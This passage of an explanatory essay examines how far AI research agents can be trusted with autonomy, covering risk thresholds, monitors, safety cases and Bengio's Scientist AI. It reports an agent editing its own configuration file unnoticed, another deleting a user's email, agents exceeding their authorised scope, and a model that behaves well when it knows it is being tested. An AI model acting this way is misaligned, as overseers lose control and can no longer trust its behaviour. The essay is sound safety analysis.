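| Change its objective | It adjusts how much novelty and reliability count when it ranks finished results. A chemist decides what to do with the ranking. | A ranking that no longer reflects what the laboratory wants |

Permissions can be more dangerous in combination than alone. A poor ranking does little harm if a chemist reads it first, but if the robot can also act on it, the ranking determines what the robot does at the mixing bench. A new objective can change how the robot uses all its other permissions, so tests of its behaviour under the current objective are weak evidence that it should be free to rewrite that objective. SAGA's three modes differ in who approves the objectives, but people arranged the laboratory tests.

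Giving a system one permission can also accidentally give it another. A robot that may run any program on its own computer can probably edit the file that contains its objective. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a similar case, in which OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In another case, an OpenClaw agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when its software compressed its working memory, and it began deleting the user's email. A locked cupboard would protect the laboratory's chemicals even if the robot lost the instruction to ask before using them.

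### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why exploring systems are hard to control by separating three things:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including the absence of harm. It is close to what we have called the purpose.
- The explicit incentives are the rules that drive the search.
- The agent incentives are whatever the agents produced by the search come to pursue.

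When someone trains a program to recognise photographs, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective, because both concern accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. For example, an experimenter who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward simulated organisms just for surviving and reproducing.

Ecoffet and colleagues then consider biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Selection for survival and reproduction did eventually produce intelligent humans. But humans also use birth control and pursue justice, love and creative work, often leaving fewer descendants as a result. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth came from this departure from evolution's explicit incentive. Safety researchers usually try to prevent such departures,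 but succeeding might also rule out the best things the search could produce. If designers allowed them, they would have little idea what the agents would end up pursuing.

The example shows that a departure can turn out well by human standards. But the same process shaped those standards, so it isn't surprising that people like the result. The departure turned out much worse for the species humans have driven to extinction.

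Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the same tension by comparing two societies that want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other a central agency controls what they study and share. The first society might publish better ways of making biological or nuclear weapons, but the second would probably make slow progress. Dividing autonomy into separate permissions allows a compromise. Scientists could choose their own questions but need approval for some experiments and publications, though someone would still have to recognise a dangerous finding before it spread.

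Searches would be easier to control if repeated runs tended to end in similar places, because designers could learn from earlier ones. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that human-level intelligence would evolve again if life started over. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence as too mixed for a simple conclusion. It includes evolution in isolated Australia and in laboratory experiments.

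### Why approval can run out

An inspector can certify a lift because tomorrow's lift will be almost the same as today's. An open-ended system, which keeps producing things that an observer cannot yet predict but can learn from, gives an inspector no such assurance. Sheth and colleagues express the difficulty as a formula. Let $h(A)\ge 0$ be the harm from a future output $A$, and let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

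$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[h(A)\mid M_t\right].$$

The observer accepts an output if this is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if there are two later moments, $t'$ and $t^*$, with $t<t'<t^*$ and

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon .$$

In other words, the evidence available today may justify accepting the next output but not a more distant one.

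Suppose the laboratory robot invents one new recipe a week, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. A fire counts as 100 units of harm and anything else as 0. The laboratory accepts up to 1 unit of expected harm per recipe, or a 1% chance of fire. From what the chemist knows today, the chance of fire is 0.2% for next week's recipe and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each week after that.

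| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Within the threshold? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The chemist can therefore approve five weeks of work but not a sixth. The risks over those five weeks still add up to about a 3% chance of a fire, so the laboratory also needs a limit on the total risk for the whole period.

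Unpredictable outputs can be harmless. A program that kept composing surprising tunes could be open-ended and still have an estimated risk close to zero. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of open-endedness alone doesn't imply a failure of alignment. The argument for caution also depends on some way for the system's outputs to cause serious harm, such as a discovery that helps someone make a dangerous biological agent.

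### Restricting actions and testing again

One might object that the laboratory could simply restrict the robot to approved actions and repeat the assessment before the five weeks run out. This can work very well. Suppose the chemist expects that, by the sixth week, the robot will have moved towards either harmless salts or unstable peroxides. There is an 80% chance of salts, with a risk of 0.2, and a 20% chance of peroxides, with a risk of 5.2. The average is

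$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times5.2=1.2,$$

as in the table. If the chemist checks which recipe the robot has produced and forbids the peroxides, the remaining risk is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, which is well within the threshold.

The check reduces the risk because the chemist can tell the two kinds of recipe apart and stop the dangerous kind before the robot mixes it. If the recipes become too complicated for the chemist to tell apart, the risk stays at 1.2. If the robot speeds up to ten recipes a week, the first approval covers only half a week.

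Human review of every iteration would slow real searches too. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. At one minute each, a person would need about eight working years to review them all.

Restricting the robot's actions can prevent it from starting a fire, but doesn't stop people from using its findings to cause harm. If the robot only writes recipes, the laboratory must also decide who may read them.

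Most of the remedies that Sheth and colleagues propose are more elaborate forms of restriction and re-testing:

- Simple monitors check every output and pass suspicious ones to stronger monitors or to people.
- Some of the overseers are AI systems that keep learning alongside the explorer.
- The explorer stays close to behaviour that people know to be safe, or has a budget for how much its outputs may change from one to the next.
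- Certain rules always apply, whatever the system discovers.
- Developers keep updating the system's training in human values, change the safety tests as its abilities change, and employ "red teams" to provoke failures.

Sheth and colleagues also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. The objection is therefore mostly about whether known kinds of control can keep up, and they do not claim that their list is a complete solution. For example, an overseer that keeps learning is hard to certify because its judgement may change after people test it.

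Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving two of these makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and a better test for peroxides could make a robotic laboratory safer without reducing its speed or novelty. But the trade-off is plausible for any fixed set of tests. Sheth and colleagues accept more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery, and say they want safety analysis before deployment rather than broad limits on development.

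### Who directs research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how much of their own AI research they leave to agents. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". It says people also choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to expand, pause or release systems. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

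By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents still needed a lot of guidance. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also classified its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the statement about priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a one-line decision to drop a project may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

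The same document shows that limiting one system's resources can shift them to other systems. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power assigned to training models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

Anthropic's figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measurement uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the upper levels:

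| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Under human supervision, AI can "complete most of a task from a high-level prompt" |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI identifies a problem, determines what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in this sense, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

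"Leads" means less than it might suggest, because at AL4 a person still decides what to ask for, while the agent has wide permission to decide how to do it. AL5 adds permission to choose the problem and to put the solution into use. Because the scale combines these permissions, it has no obvious place for an agent that chooses its own questions but needs approval for every experiment.

The 26% is also an uncertain estimate. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

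People supervising agents at this scale rarely approve individual actions. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second automatic system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. Since a program gave nearly all the approvals, the agents had a great deal of autonomy in the sense used here.

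To estimate how many harmful actions get past the monitor, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many it missed, because the number of blocked actions doesn't include the misses. Even if the monitor caught all of 1,000 planted actions, we could only be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 0.3% for actions like those in the test.

Newer evidence shows agents doing more of the work while people remain in charge. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. METR, an independent research organisation, published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. It found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It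 also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR's report is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. But Anthropic invited them and redacted much of what they wrote, and McCandlish accepts that the redactions make their work harder to check. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

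OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to delegate more to AI systems, but neither says it is ready to let a system build its successors alone. OpenAI hopes to have a system by March 2028 that would generate research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Infobae reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models, the most capable of their time, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

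### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Research acceleration* describe how AI agents acted beyond their authorised scope during tests and training in 2026, and how developers paused some of their work. Developers therefore now need to justify training before they continue it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases.

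On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts:

1. Alignment training should make the model less likely to attempt harm. Developers remove flawed tasks, avoid rewarding exploits, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
2. Containment should stop harmful attempts from reaching anything outside. Developers repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments, using models from the training run itself, to find gaps.
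3. Monitoring should detect harmful attempts in time. A live system alerts a person and automatically pauses the run, and the agents cannot alter the stored records of what they did.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought full implementation would be far better than current practice but was unsure it would be enough.

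By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to the public. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

A convincing safety case would have to show that the protections do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail to stop 5% of harmful attempts. If the failures are independent, only

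$$0.05^3=0.0125\%$$

of attempts get past all three. But if one attempt in 100 uses a method that defeats all of them, more than 1% get through, which is at least 80 times as many. For example, a model that knows when it is in a test might behave well for the people assessing its alignment and also for those assessing the monitor. The case would also have to cover the abilities that the model acquires during the run, because a test environment that contained the model last month may not contain it now. Each approval would need an end date or a level of ability at which it expires.

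In a further proposal on 30 November, OpenAI suggested applying this idea across the industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems above agreed levels of capability, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first level would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model. To decide when a model has reached a level, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and can be calculated from its average surprise per word-piece:

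$$\text{perplexity}=2^{\text{average surprise in bits}}.$$

A model with an average surprise of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research without reaching the perplexity level that requires a new safety case. OpenAI's proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

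### Scientist AI

A safety case tries to show that people can contain and monitor an agent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed avoiding the agent altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer. It would weigh many theories instead of trusting the most likely one:

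$$P(y\mid q,D)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,P(y\mid q,\theta),$$

where $y$ is a possible answer to the question $q$, $D$ is the data and $\theta$ is a theory.

Suppose the chemist asks whether a mixture will explode. A theory with a probability of 90% gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion, and a rival with a probability of 10% gives a 30% chance. The combined estimate is

$$0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times30\%=3.09\%.$$

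With a limit of 1%, the laboratory would refuse the test, although it would have allowed it based on the more likely theory alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the probability of harm is too high. They also want the system to help scientists with their research. For instance, it could estimate how much the laboratory would learn from each experiment, while people decided which ones to run. It would then advise on questions without permission to act, spend or change its own objective.

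This is a research plan. Before a laboratory could rely on it, its supporters would have to show, among other things, that training produces a system whose answers depend only on the evidence, not on the effects of giving them. Otherwise the system might make a prediction because people would believe it and make it come true. Its probabilities would also have to be reliable for unfamiliar mixtures. All the available theories may be wrong about these, and if none of them allows for an explosion, averaging over them won't predict it either.

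Users of a Scientist AI could also undo the separation between predicting and acting. If someone repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, and connected the answers to the robot's arms, the combined system would be an agent. The laboratory would have to control that connection as carefully as it controls the robot. Finally, a Scientist AI would have to be useful enough to compete with agents. In *ExplorationBench*, systems that chose their own experiments learned far more than they did from a fixed set of random ones. A Scientist AI might keep that advantage by recommending each experiment in response to the last, but the search could move only as fast as people approved and ran the tests.
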